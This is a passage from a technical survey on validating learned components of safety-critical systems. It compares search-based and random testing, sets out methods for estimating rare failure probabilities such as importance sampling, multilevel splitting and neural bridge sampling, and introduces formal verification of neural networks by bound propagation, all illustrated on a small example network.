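The measure can mislead if the grid misses a failure region. If the tester shifts this grid by half a step, its lowest point is (0.05, 0.05), where s is 0.1 and the system passes. The reference set then contains nothing from the small triangle, and a search that never tested a point near it could still get an excellent score. Sorokin and colleagues prove that the error of the measure shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing, but only if the grid has at least one point in every failure region. They acknowledge that they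 could not check this condition for their own driving system.

A fine grid is feasible only in a small input space. A grid with 25 values for each of three variables required 15,625 simulations, which took 43 or 87 hours (the paper gives both figures). A fourth variable would multiply this by 25, to at least 45 days. At the same speed, a grid over CARLA's ten weather parameters would take some 30 million years. The paper therefore recommends the measure for comparing algorithms in research, not for judging a test campaign in practice. For larger spaces, it suggests replacing the simulator with a surrogate, or using mathematical test functions with an added failure rule, much like the example network.

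### Valet parking and handwritten digits

The first system in the experiment was an industrial automated valet parking system from Bosch, which follows a planned path to a free parking space and detects obstacles by laser. In the test scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind an object and crosses the car's path. The search could vary the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian set off. Its two fitness functions were the distance between the car and the pedestrian, and the car's speed when they were closest. Failure was defined by three oracles of increasing strictness. The loosest required the car to come fairly close to the pedestrian at more than 1 metre per second, and the strictest required it to come very close at more than 2 metres per second.

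The second system was a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The search distorted images of the digit 5 by moving points on the curves of its strokes. One fitness function was the network's confidence in "5" minus its highest confidence in any other digit, and the other was the brightness of the strokes. An image counted as a failure if the network's confidence in a wrong digit exceeded its confidence in "5" by more than 0.5, 0.7 or 0.95, depending on which of the three oracles was used.

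Sorokin and colleagues compared random testing with three Pareto-based algorithms:

- NSGA-II.
- A diversified NSGA-II, with an extra fitness function that rewards distance from earlier tests. In each generation it also replaces the most dominated scenarios with random ones.
- OMOPSO, a particle swarm method, in which each candidate moves through the input space and adjusts its course towards good positions found so far.

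Each method ran ten times, with 2,000 simulations per run for the parking system and 1,000 classifications per run for the digits. The researchers scored every failure a method found during a run, not just those in the final population. This makes the test fairer to the searches than the argument from dimensions, which considers only where the searches end up.

The table gives the average CID for the parking system.

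| Oracle | Failing share of grid | Random testing | NSGA-II | Diversified NSGA-II | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Medium | 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Strict | 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random testing had the best average in every row, and it stayed ahead when the researchers built the reference set with a coarser grid or a different sampling method. For the digits, it was significantly better than all three algorithms under every oracle. Across both systems, it was significantly better than NSGA-II and OMOPSO in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was NSGA-II on the parking system with the strict oracle, where the difference could be due to chance.

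Diversification closed 60.6% of the gap between NSGA-II and random testing on the parking system and 43.7% on the digits, an average of 52.1%. Random testing was still significantly better in four of the six cases, and there was no significant difference in the other two.

In one run of each method on the parking system, NSGA-II found 429 failures with the loose oracle and random testing found 89, but NSGA-II's failures were close together while those from random testing were spread over the failure region. The pattern was the same with the strict oracle, where NSGA-II found 111 failures and random testing found 10. NSGA-II was the better tool for falsification because it found more failures and found its first one sooner, after 1.5 to 4.5 iterations on average depending on the oracle, compared with 5 to 10 for random testing.

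How well the result generalizes depends on how rare failures are. On the digits, 18% to 27% of the grid points failed, so random testing found failures easily and was almost certain to cover them well. The strict oracle for the parking system is a harder test because only 0.4% of scenarios fail. At that rate, 2,000 random tests contain about eight failures, and random testing's lead over NSGA-II was no longer significant. If failures were ten times rarer, nearly half of all random runs would find none. Random testing can compete with search only when the budget is large enough for it to hit each failure region several times.

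Earlier comparisons measured diversity, meaning how different the found failures are from one another, and their results conflicted. In their review, Sorokin and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ebadi and colleagues in which a genetic algorithm found more diverse failures than random testing. They also cite work by Humeniuk and colleagues on a lane-keeping system in which random testing did better than NSGA-II. The two groups used different measures. Diversity is also a poor substitute for coverage. Failures in two tight clusters at opposite ends of a failure region are far apart on average, even though the space between the clusters is untested.

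### Searches that aim for spread

If converging is the problem, a search can be built not to converge. The best-known design is illumination search, which fills a map instead of improving a population. Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021), in *DeepHyperion*, brought it to the testing of neural networks, using an algorithm called MAP-Elites. The axes of the map are features that a person can interpret, such as the boldness of a handwritten digit and the number of breaks in its strokes. Each cell holds the worst-handled input found so far with that combination of features. The program works as follows:

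1. It generates a varied set of valid inputs, runs them and places each in its cell.
2. It picks a filled cell at random, whatever its fitness, and slightly alters the input there.
3. It runs the altered input and works out which cell it belongs to.
4. If the cell is empty, or holds an input that the system handles better, the new input takes the place. The program then returns to step 2.

An input can replace only another input in its own cell, so a severe failure in one part of the map cannot displace a mild one elsewhere. On the example network, with speed and fog as features and cells of 0.1 by 0.1, the corner cell at (0, 0) would get its own entry. Half of that cell slopes towards the small failure region, so small changes to the entry would soon lead there. The flat band that stops a local search does not stop this one, because any passing input can fill an empty cell.

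The map depends heavily on the choice of features. If the only feature were the difference between speed and fog, (0, 0) and (1, 1) would share a cell, and the map would keep only (0, 0), which has the lower margin. Zohdinasab and colleagues had human assessors label existing inputs, then looked for formulas that matched the labels. The formula for breaks in a digit's strokes correlated well with the labels (0.90), but the one for smoothness hardly did (0.05). *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) describes a later tool, DeepTheia, that extracts the features automatically with a generative image model.

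Zohdinasab and colleagues report that, for both digit recognition and a simulated car that had to stay in its lane, DeepHyperion explored the feature space widely, while existing tools exposed failures only in a narrow part of it. These results do not yet show how much of the failure region DeepHyperion covered. As Sorokin and colleagues object, a well-filled map shows how many kinds of input the search has tried, but nobody compared the failures in it with a reference set of all failures. Each cell of the map also keeps only one input, however much of the failure region the cell contains. Sorokin and colleagues left DeepHyperion out of their experiment because it doesn't use Pareto ranking, so their result is not evidence against it. Researchers have since used the same family of algorithms elsewhere. For example, *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity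 Algorithm* (2025) uses it to generate terrain on which legged robots fall in different ways.

Another remedy is to learn the shape of the failure region during the search. NSGA-II-SVM, the algorithm in Sorokin and Kerscher's *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024), alternates between searching and learning. It runs NSGA-II for a few generations and then trains a support vector machine on all scenarios simulated so far. A support vector machine is a classifier that, here, separates passing from failing inputs with a boundary, possibly curved, that leaves as wide a gap as possible on either side. The algorithm then draws 30 random scenarios from the region where the classifier predicts failure, simulates them, and starts the next round of NSGA-II from the best scenarios found. An older method used decision trees, which can only cut parallel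 to the axes and would turn the slanted edge of the large triangle in the example network into a staircase.

On the valet parking system, with about 1,000 simulations per run, NSGA-II-SVM found 93 distinct failures on average, the decision-tree method 69 and random testing 28. These figures do not contradict the CID result, because they measure something else. Sorokin and Kerscher divided the failing part of the objective space into cells and called two failures distinct if they fell into different cells. A slow pedestrian who sets off early and a fast one who sets off late count as one failure if the car passes both at the same distance and speed. The 93 failures are therefore well spread over outcomes, but this is little evidence that they are well spread over scenarios. The classifier also cannot predict a failure region from which it has seen no failure. If all the failures in its training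 data came from the large triangle, it would probably label (0, 0) as safe.

Novelty search drops the fitness function and rewards a test only for being far from earlier ones. Flat areas therefore don't hinder it, but nothing steers it toward failures either, and it closely resembles the adaptive random testing used on ordinary software. Testers of neural networks have mostly combined it with a conventional search. DeepJanus, a tool by Riccio and Tonella, does this to find the boundary between passing and failing inputs, and the diversified NSGA-II in the coverage experiment took its two main components from DeepJanus. The 52.1% is thus the best available measure of what novelty adds to a Pareto search, but it comes from only two systems.

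Later studies agree that diversification improves a search, but few of them compare it with random testing. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, added a diversity objective to an existing tool for testing reinforcement-learning agents. They grouped failures by the path the agent took and counted the groups. The new version found up to 83% more groups for a self-driving car and up to 40% more for a parking agent. They compared it with the older single-objective search, which had found more failures than random testing in its original study. This comparison does not show whether random testing would have found as many groups. *FairTest* (2026), which tests teams of learning agents, reports that screening candidates by Pareto dominance increased both the number of failures and their coverage, also compared with the same search without screening.

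Pareto search beats random testing when the goal is to find the Pareto front. *TESTNAV* (2026) searches for the combinations of image disturbances that do the most damage for the least visible change. In one experiment, it scored 0.704 for how efficiently it recovered those combinations, compared with 0.510 for random search. This fits the argument from dimensions, according to which such a search should find the front and little else.

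Recent studies that do compare the coverage of search and random testing find little difference. Humeniuk and colleagues ran driving tests in which they chose the other vehicle's starting position and speed using either a genetic algorithm or random sampling. The genetic algorithm found slightly more clusters of failures, but the difference was not significant. For applications built on language models, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) reports the same average coverage, 78%, for a diversified search and for random sampling, although the search found many more failures.

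## How is the probability of a rare failure estimated?

How often a system will fail in use depends on which scenarios make it fail and how likely those scenarios are. An engineer therefore cannot estimate P_fail from a set of failures alone, even one that covers every failure region, and needs the operational distribution p as well as a simulator.

### Plain Monte Carlo sampling

The simplest method draws N scenarios independently from p, runs them all, and divides the number of failures by N. Nothing steers the choice of scenarios, so the share of failures is an unbiased estimate of P_fail, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions. Sinha, O’Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, give its expected squared error, relative to the true value, as

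(1 − P_fail) / (N × P_fail)

The square root of this is the relative standard error. When failures are rare, 1 − P_fail is close to 1, so the relative standard error is about one divided by the square root of N × P_fail, the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which means ten million runs if one scenario in 100,000 fails. At five minutes per run, the average in the driving tests of Ul Haq and colleagues, a single computer would need 95 years. But the number of scenario parameters does not appear in the formula, so for a given failure probability, plain sampling needs no more runs with a thousand parameters than with two.

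On the example network, the density 4(1 − x1)(1 − x2) gives more weight to slow driving in clear air. Under this density, the large triangle had a probability of 0.0043 and the small one 0.0048, or 0.0091 in total. Estimating that total with a relative standard error of 10% takes 0.9909 / (0.0091 × 0.01), or about 10,900 runs.

### When every run passes

If none of n runs fails, the estimate is zero, which is probably too low. The tester can still rule out large values. A system with failure probability P passes n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − P)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − P) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Because ln(1 − P) is close to −P for small P, the result is

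P ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n runs without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its failure probability is approximately 3/n. A system that failed more often than this would get through n runs without a failure less than 5% of the time. After 300 passes, for example, the limit is 1%. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credit the rule to Hanley and give it for n above 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, they recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

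Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take far longer, because the fleet would have to cause about 96 deaths first. At the human rate, this means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. By the 3/n rule, this showed only that their death rate was below about 230 per 100 million miles, a bound more than 200 times the human rate.

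The rule also has conditions that are easy to break. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, lists several:

- The inputs in future use must have exactly the same distribution as those in the test.
- Someone must notice and record every failure, including failures that another fault hides.
- The outcome of one run must not depend on earlier runs.

His example for the first condition is software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If that combination never came up in the recorded history but occurs now and then in a new application, the software will fail there, even though the two input distributions differ at only one point. In another case, the developers of a program assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program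 soon stopped working properly. The tests had never varied the GPS signal, so running more of them would not have revealed the dependence.

A simulator makes the third condition easy to meet, since it can start each run from the same state. It doesn't help with the first condition, because p is still a model someone has made of the traffic or the weather.

### Importance sampling

Plain sampling spends nearly all its runs on scenarios that pass. Importance sampling draws scenarios from another distribution q, the proposal, which favours failures, and then corrects for having done so. Let F again be the set of failing scenarios. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

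P_fail = ∫ p(x) dx = ∫ [ p(x) / q(x) ] q(x) dx, with both integrals over F

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from q in which each failure counts with weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

and each pass counts as zero. The tester therefore draws N scenarios from q, runs them, adds up the weights of those that fail and divides by N. A failure that q makes a hundred times more likely than p does counts as a hundredth of a failure.

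The estimate is unbiased only if q can produce every failure that p can. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) states this condition as q > 0 wherever a failure has p > 0.

The table compares four proposals on the example network, with the same density as before. The last column gives the number of runs needed for a standard error of 10% of the value in the third column.

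| Source of the scenarios | Share of runs that fail | Estimate converges to | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operational distribution p | 0.9% | 0.0091 | 10,900 |
| Uniform over the whole square | 8.1% | 0.0091 | 22,900 |
| Half from a square of side 0.4 at (1, 1), half from a square of side 0.05 at (0, 0) | 50% | 0.0091 | 150 |
| Only from the square of side 0.4 at (1, 1) | 50% | 0.0043 | 220 |

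Uniform sampling produces nine times as many failures as plain sampling but needs twice as many runs. Only one scenario in 800 lands in the small triangle, and each of those has a weight of nearly 4, so the estimate jumps whenever one is drawn. A high failure rate therefore doesn't show that a proposal is good. The proposal in the third row needs only about one-seventieth as many runs as plain sampling, but only a tester who already knows both regions could design it.

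The proposal in the last row violates the condition because it never produces a scenario near (0, 0). With 1,000 runs, the tester would report a failure probability of 0.0043 with a standard error of 0.0002. The true value is 24 standard errors away. The standard error reflects only how much the weights in the sample vary, so it can't account for a region with no sampled scenarios. More runs would narrow the interval around the same wrong value.

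A simple precaution is to draw a tenth of the scenarios from p itself. The condition then holds, and the estimate is right on average. In 1,000 runs, however, there is only a 38% chance that at least one scenario lands in the small triangle. Each such failure has a weight of 10, so a single one raises the estimate by 0.01, from about 0.0043 to 0.0143. In the other 62% of cases, the estimate stays near 0.0043, much the same wrong answer as before.

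### The cross-entropy method

The best possible proposal is the operational distribution restricted to failures:

q*(x) = p(x) / P_fail if x fails, and 0 otherwise

Every weight is then p(x)/q*(x) = P_fail, so a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because writing it down requires the very number the tester is looking for. The cross-entropy method approximates it with a simple family of distributions, for instance bell curves with an adjustable centre and width:

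1. It draws scenarios from the current proposal, which at first is p or something close to it.
2. It runs them and selects those with the lowest margins, say the lowest tenth.
3. It weights each selected scenario by p/q, to correct for the current proposal, and fits a new proposal to the weighted selection. With bell curves, this means taking the weighted mean and spread.
4. It repeats the first three steps until a tenth of the scenarios fail.
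5. It draws a last batch from the final proposal and computes an importance sampling estimate.

Step 3 fits q by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the weighted average of −log q(x) over the selected runs. Minimising it over the failures themselves would bring q as close to q* as the chosen family allows. Step 2 needs a margin to select runs, because a pass or fail result would not show which passing runs came closest to failing.

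A single bell curve has one peak, so it fits two separate failure regions poorly. On the example network, the tenth of scenarios with the lowest margins have margins below about 0.45, and six out of seven of them lie on the side of the large triangle. The fitted curve can centre on that side and put very little probability near (0, 0), or it can spread over most of the square and lose its advantage.

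Delecki and colleagues observed this failure in a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller tries to keep upright while random forces push it. The rod can fall left or right, and about one run in 50,000 ends in a fall. The cross-entropy method learned to push in one direction only. Over ten trials, its estimates were on average 54% too low, with a spread of just 5 percentage points. If both falls are about equally likely, missing one accounts for nearly the whole error. The close agreement between the trials would reassure a tester who did not know the true value.

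Their remedy is a proposal that depends on the system's current state. At each time step, a small neural network takes in the state and outputs a bell curve for sampling the next disturbance. For the pendulum, it can learn to push left when the rod leans left and right when it leans right, so a single network produces both kinds of fall. If d(x | s) is the operational density of disturbance x in state s and q(x | s) is its density under the proposal, the weight of a run is the product of d(x | s)/q(x | s) over its steps. Long products like this can vary enormously. If q makes each disturbance just 5% likelier than d does, a 200-step run has a weight of about 1/17,000.

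To train the network, Delecki and colleagues keep a set of runs and repeatedly draw a possible replacement for each from the current proposal. They accept or reject each replacement using a random rule that gradually makes the set resemble a sample from the failure distribution. They then fit the network to the set. Hardly any runs fail at first, so they replace the sharp division between pass and fail with a smooth curve that gives some credit to runs that nearly failed.

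The table shows the average size of the error relative to the true probability, over ten trials of 50,000 simulations.

| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
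| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The F-16 case looks the hardest, with six disturbances at each of 200 time steps. The "true" probabilities are estimates from ten million plain runs. For the pendulum, those runs contain about 196 failures, so the reference value has a standard error of 7%. The 6% in the table is therefore indistinguishable from error in the reference value.

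### Multilevel splitting

Another approach avoids designing a proposal and breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. Choose margins L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K = 0. To fail, a scenario must first have a margin below L₁, then below L₂, and so on, which gives

P_fail = P(m < L₁) × P(m < L₂ | m < L₁) × … × P(m < 0 | m < L_K−1)

A probability of one in a million becomes a product of six factors of 0.1, and a few hundred runs can estimate each factor reasonably well. Adaptive multilevel splitting chooses the levels as it goes:

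1. It draws N scenarios from p and runs them.
2. It sets the next level so that a fixed share of the scenarios, say a tenth, lies below it.
3. It discards the others and copies the survivors until there are N scenarios again.
4. It moves each copy with several small random changes and rejects any change that takes the scenario back above the level. The acceptance rule also takes p into account, so that the moved copies are distributed like p restricted to margins below the level.
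5. It returns to step 2 until the level reaches zero, and then multiplies the shares together.

Step 4 is an example of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a distribution by repeatedly altering a point and accepting or rejecting the result. The method works poorly if these moves cannot take a copy from one part of the surviving set to another, because the copy then explores only the part where it began.

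On the example network, the surviving set separates into two parts once the level drops below 0.6, because it no longer includes the flat band in the middle. Small changes cannot move a scenario from one part to the other, so splitting can reach the small failure region only if at least one initial scenario has s below 0.1. Each scenario has a 1.9% probability of this, so the chance of missing the region is 15% with 100 initial scenarios and practically zero with 1,000. Splitting does much better here than the local search of an earlier section, which reached the corner from 1 in 200 starting points, because the density p puts more of the initial scenarios near (0, 0).

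### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha and colleagues replace the hard levels of splitting with a gradual penalty. Each stage k has its own distribution, proportional to

ρ_k(x) = p(x) × exp( −β_k × max(m(x), 0) )

At the first stage β is zero, which leaves p unchanged. As β grows, passing scenarios become less likely, and for very large β only failures remain. Unlike a hard level, the penalty has a slope wherever the margin has one, so the sampler can use that slope to find the direction of failure.

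1. The program draws N scenarios from p.
2. It chooses the next β as large as it can without losing too much overlap between the new distribution and the current one.
3. It resamples the scenarios, favouring those that are more likely under the new distribution.
4. It moves each scenario by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the scenario as a ball that gets a random push and rolls over a landscape whose low points are the likely scenarios. This requires the gradients of p and of the margin.
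5. It trains a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network, to map the scenarios onto a standard bell curve.
6. It estimates the ratio between the total masses (the integrals) of ρ_k+1 and ρ_k by comparing the two sets of scenarios. This comparison is called bridge sampling. It is more accurate when the distributions overlap, and mapping both onto nearly the same bell curve makes them overlap more.
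7. It returns to step 2 until a preset share of the scenarios fail. The estimate of P_fail is the product of all the ratios and that final share.

The number of stages grows with the logarithm of 1/P_fail. The computation needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of that logarithm, whereas for plain sampling it grows in proportion to 1/P_fail. This result assumes that the moves in step 4 mix well, meaning that the scenarios reach every part of the distribution.

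Sinha and colleagues gave all methods equal budgets of 50,000 to 100,000 simulations. The table shows the relative mean-square error over ten trials. An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical deviation of 10% from the true value, and an error of 1 to a deviation of 100%.

| Problem | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test function | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.18 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
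| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Racing car, AttentionAgentRacer | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.23 |
| Racing car, WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

Neural bridge sampling had the lowest error on every problem, but for the racing cars, an error of 0.23 means a typical deviation of nearly 50%. The figures for these two problems exclude any bias, because even two million plain runs were too few to estimate the true probabilities accurately enough to measure it.

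Systems with similar average scores can differ in how often they fail badly. The two racing programs both drive from images using neural networks, and their average scores are almost identical, at 903 and 899. But the first program is more than twice as likely as the second to get a very low score, of 150 or less.

MountainCar is a small control problem in which a neural network must drive an underpowered car up a hill. Other researchers had formally verified this network for a car that starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a slight random speed at the start, which took it outside the verified conditions, and the network then failed about 16 times in a million. Splitting did worse than plain sampling because its small random moves barely explored the failure region, which has a very irregular shape. Neural bridge sampling without the normalizing flow also did worse than plain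 sampling.

Plain sampling remains the better choice when failures are not especially rare. On the two-dimensional test function, it was more efficient than all the adaptive methods for failure probabilities above about one in a thousand, because their extra stages added more work than they saved.

### Estimating the probability on a surrogate

All the methods so far need thousands of simulations. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use a few hundred to train a surrogate and then estimate the failure probability on the surrogate, which costs almost nothing to run. Theirs is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the probability of failure at each point and also how uncertain the prediction is. It can learn from pass or fail alone, without a margin. In each round, the method picks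 three new scenarios to simulate:

- The first is where the surrogate is most uncertain, with a preference for scenarios that are likely under p.
- The second is on the predicted boundary, where the surrogate puts the chance of failure near one half. It also favours likely scenarios at first.
- The third is a random draw from the predicted failure region in proportion to p.

The first two rules' preference for likely scenarios fades over time. At the end, the method evaluates the surrogate on a 500-by-500 grid and adds up the share of p at the points where it predicts failure. The method also returns the most likely failure it has simulated.

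Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing approach. A flight simulator generated the images from two parameters, the approach angle and the distance to the runway. An image counted as a failure if the network missed the runway. In 999 simulations, the method found 571 failures, where plain sampling would have found about six. It estimated the failure probability at 0.0058, and the estimate had settled after little more than 400 simulations. This is the probability that the network misses the runway in an image, not the probability of an accident. The researchers write that the work was supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

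Nobody knows the true value for the runway detector, so the evidence on accuracy comes from artificial problems. On one with two separate square failure regions, the estimate after 999 simulations was off by 0.7%. With the same surrogate but evenly spread or random scenarios, the error was between 17% and 27%. A second experiment on this problem, with only 90 simulations per run, tested the selection rules separately:

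| Selection rules | Share of runs that fail | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| Failure region only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

Refining the boundary without exploring tended to concentrate on one region and miss the other. The first rule accounted for nearly all of the improvement in the probability estimate, and the difference between 4.4% and 3.6% is small for an average of five repetitions. The other two rules mainly produced more failures.

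On the example network, the first rule would find the small failure region at once. Before any simulation, the surrogate is equally uncertain everywhere, so the rule picks the most likely scenario, (0, 0), which happens to lie in that region. Under a uniform distribution, the method would have to find the region by exploring. If it never did, the surrogate would wrongly predict that (0, 0) passes, and the fine grid would reproduce the error. Importance sampling on a surrogate gives an unbiased estimate of the surrogate's failure probability, but not necessarily of the system's.

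Moss and colleagues used a grid because their system has two parameters. With ten parameters, a grid with 500 values per parameter would have about 10²⁷ points, so problems with more parameters need another way to sample the surrogate. The time to fit a Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of simulations.

### Sampling the failures themselves

Sometimes an engineer wants to see typical failures rather than estimate the failure probability. The ideal proposal q* describes these failures, since every draw from it is a failure and likely failures are drawn more often than unlikely ones. On the example network, 53% of draws from q* would lie in the small triangle and 47% in the large one.

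For small problems, it is possible to sample q* almost exactly. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, start from v(s), the probability that a run in state s will end in failure. It is 1 in a failure state and 0 in a state where the run has ended safely. In any other state, it is the average of v over the possible next states. Dynamic programming works backwards from the failures and fills in v for every state. The sampler then chooses each disturbance x with probability

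p(x | s) × v(s′) / v(s)

where s′ is the state that x leads to. When these factors are multiplied over a whole run, the values of v cancel except the first and the last, and the probability of the run is exactly its probability under q*.

The number of states makes this difficult. In the researchers' driving example, a self-driving car turns left across traffic, and each vehicle can be in any of 900 states, so two vehicles have 810,000 joint states and five have about 600 trillion. They therefore solved the problem for the tested car and one other vehicle at a time, then trained a neural network to combine the solutions. With both two and five vehicles, this method found more failures than plain sampling, uniform disturbances or the cross-entropy method.

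Larger problems call for Markov chain methods. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. One step from a scenario x has two parts:

1. Propose x′ = x + τ∇log ρ(x) + noise, where ρ is the target density and τ the step size. The gradient pulls the scenario towards higher density, and the noise, with variance 2τ, keeps it from settling at the nearest peak.
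2. Accept x′ or stay at x, with a probability that corrects for the error of taking steps of finite size.

Their target is p(x) multiplied by the exponential of a cost that increases with the severity of the failure. This target is a softened version of q* that makes passing scenarios rare but still possible.

On the example network, a local search stops at (0.3, 0.3) because the margin is flat there. The Langevin sampler with the target ρ_k of neural bridge sampling also follows the slope of the density p, so it drifts from that point towards slower speeds and clearer air until it reaches the small triangle. A sampler that starts in fast driving and thick fog ends up in the large triangle if β is large enough. A sampler must cross the flat band, where the margin is 0.6, to move from one triangle to the other. With β = 20, the penalty alone makes each point of the band about 160,000 times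 less likely than it would be if the system failed there. The mix of failures found in any realistic number of steps therefore depends on where the samplers started, not on the true proportions of 53 to 47.

Dawson and Fan warn of this slow movement between separate groups of failures. They run many chains in parallel from different starting points and gradually increase the weight of the cost, which is called tempering. They also alternate between finding failures and using the samples to repair the system's design. To check the result, they ran each repaired design on 100,000 random scenarios. For a swarm of drones in the wind and for a power grid, two optimisation-based methods had wrongly indicated that the repaired designs no longer failed, but the random scenarios still included many bad outcomes. Dawson and Fan's samples predicted the worst cases accurately. Using gradients made each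 run two to three times slower but usually reduced the number of rounds enough to save time overall, especially on problems with many parameters.

Testers can use diffusion models, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to reach separate groups of failures. Such a model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. A tester can train one on scenarios labelled with their margins, use it to generate scenarios intended to have lower margins than any so far, simulate those and train it again. Each sample starts from fresh noise, so the model can produce failures in two regions without crossing the band between them. However, it is unlikely to generate scenarios from a region with no examples in the training data.

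A tester cannot estimate P_fail from samples of q* alone, because the samples would look the same if every failure were a thousand times rarer. To estimate it, the tester can fit a proposal to the samples and use it for importance sampling, provided that the proposal's density is easy to calculate. Normalizing flows are designed to make this calculation easy, and Sinha and colleagues point out that the flows from their method can serve as proposals afterwards. Calculating the density of a diffusion model takes considerably more computation.

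## What can formal verification prove about a learned component?

Test runs that pass can lower the upper bound on the probability of failure, but never to zero. Formal verification can rule out failure, even on inputs nobody thought to test.

### How to state a property

A property of a network f consists of an input set X and a forbidden output set Y. The verifier has to answer one question:

is there an x in X such that f(x) is in Y?

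For the example network, X could be the whole square and Y all negative margins. X is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and a few linear inequalities describe Y. This is also the usual format in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, each task there consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the property file describes what a counterexample would look like. A tool can give three answers:

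- "Safe" means that no input in X leads to a forbidden output. The description of the counterexample has no solution.
- "Unsafe" means that the tool has found a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it.
- "Unknown" means that the tool ran out of time or that its method was too coarse to decide.

A verifier is sound if it never returns "safe" when a counterexample exists in the model it analyses, and complete if it always returns "safe" or "unsafe" given enough time. A tool that returns "unknown" for everything is sound but useless, so the difficulty is making a verifier both sound and precise.

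### Bounding the output

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of each input and works out, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each unit's value. On the example network, with the whole square as the input set, it goes as follows:

1. Each input lies between 0 and 1, so s = x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2.
2. s − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU term lies between 0 and 1.
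3. 0.1 − s lies between −1.9 and 0.1, so the second ReLU term lies between 0 and 0.1, and 12 times that term lies between 0 and 1.2.
4. The margin is 0.6 minus both terms, so it lies between 0.6 − 1 − 1.2 = −1.6 and 0.6.

The true minimum is −0.6. The lower bound of −1.6 is too low because it combines the worst value of each term. The first term reaches 1 only at s = 2 and the second reaches 0.1 only at s = 0, so no input produces both. The bound is still correct, since the margin never falls below it, but a tester can't use it to determine whether the margin becomes negative.

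The same method can produce a proof on a smaller box. If both inputs lie between 0.1 and 0.75, s lies between 0.2 and 1.5. The second term is then always zero and the first is at most 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.1 for all of the infinitely many scenarios in the box.

Linear bounds keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Suppose that a unit's input z can lie anywhere between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its output then lies below the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, and above any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1:

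αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The verifier replaces each ReLU by one of these lines, depending on the sign of the weight that follows it, and ends up with a bound that is a linear function of the inputs. For the example network over the whole square, the upper lines are s/2 for the first term and 1.2 − 0.6s for 12 times the second. This gives

m ≥ 0.6 − s/2 − (1.2 − 0.6s) = 0.1s − 0.6

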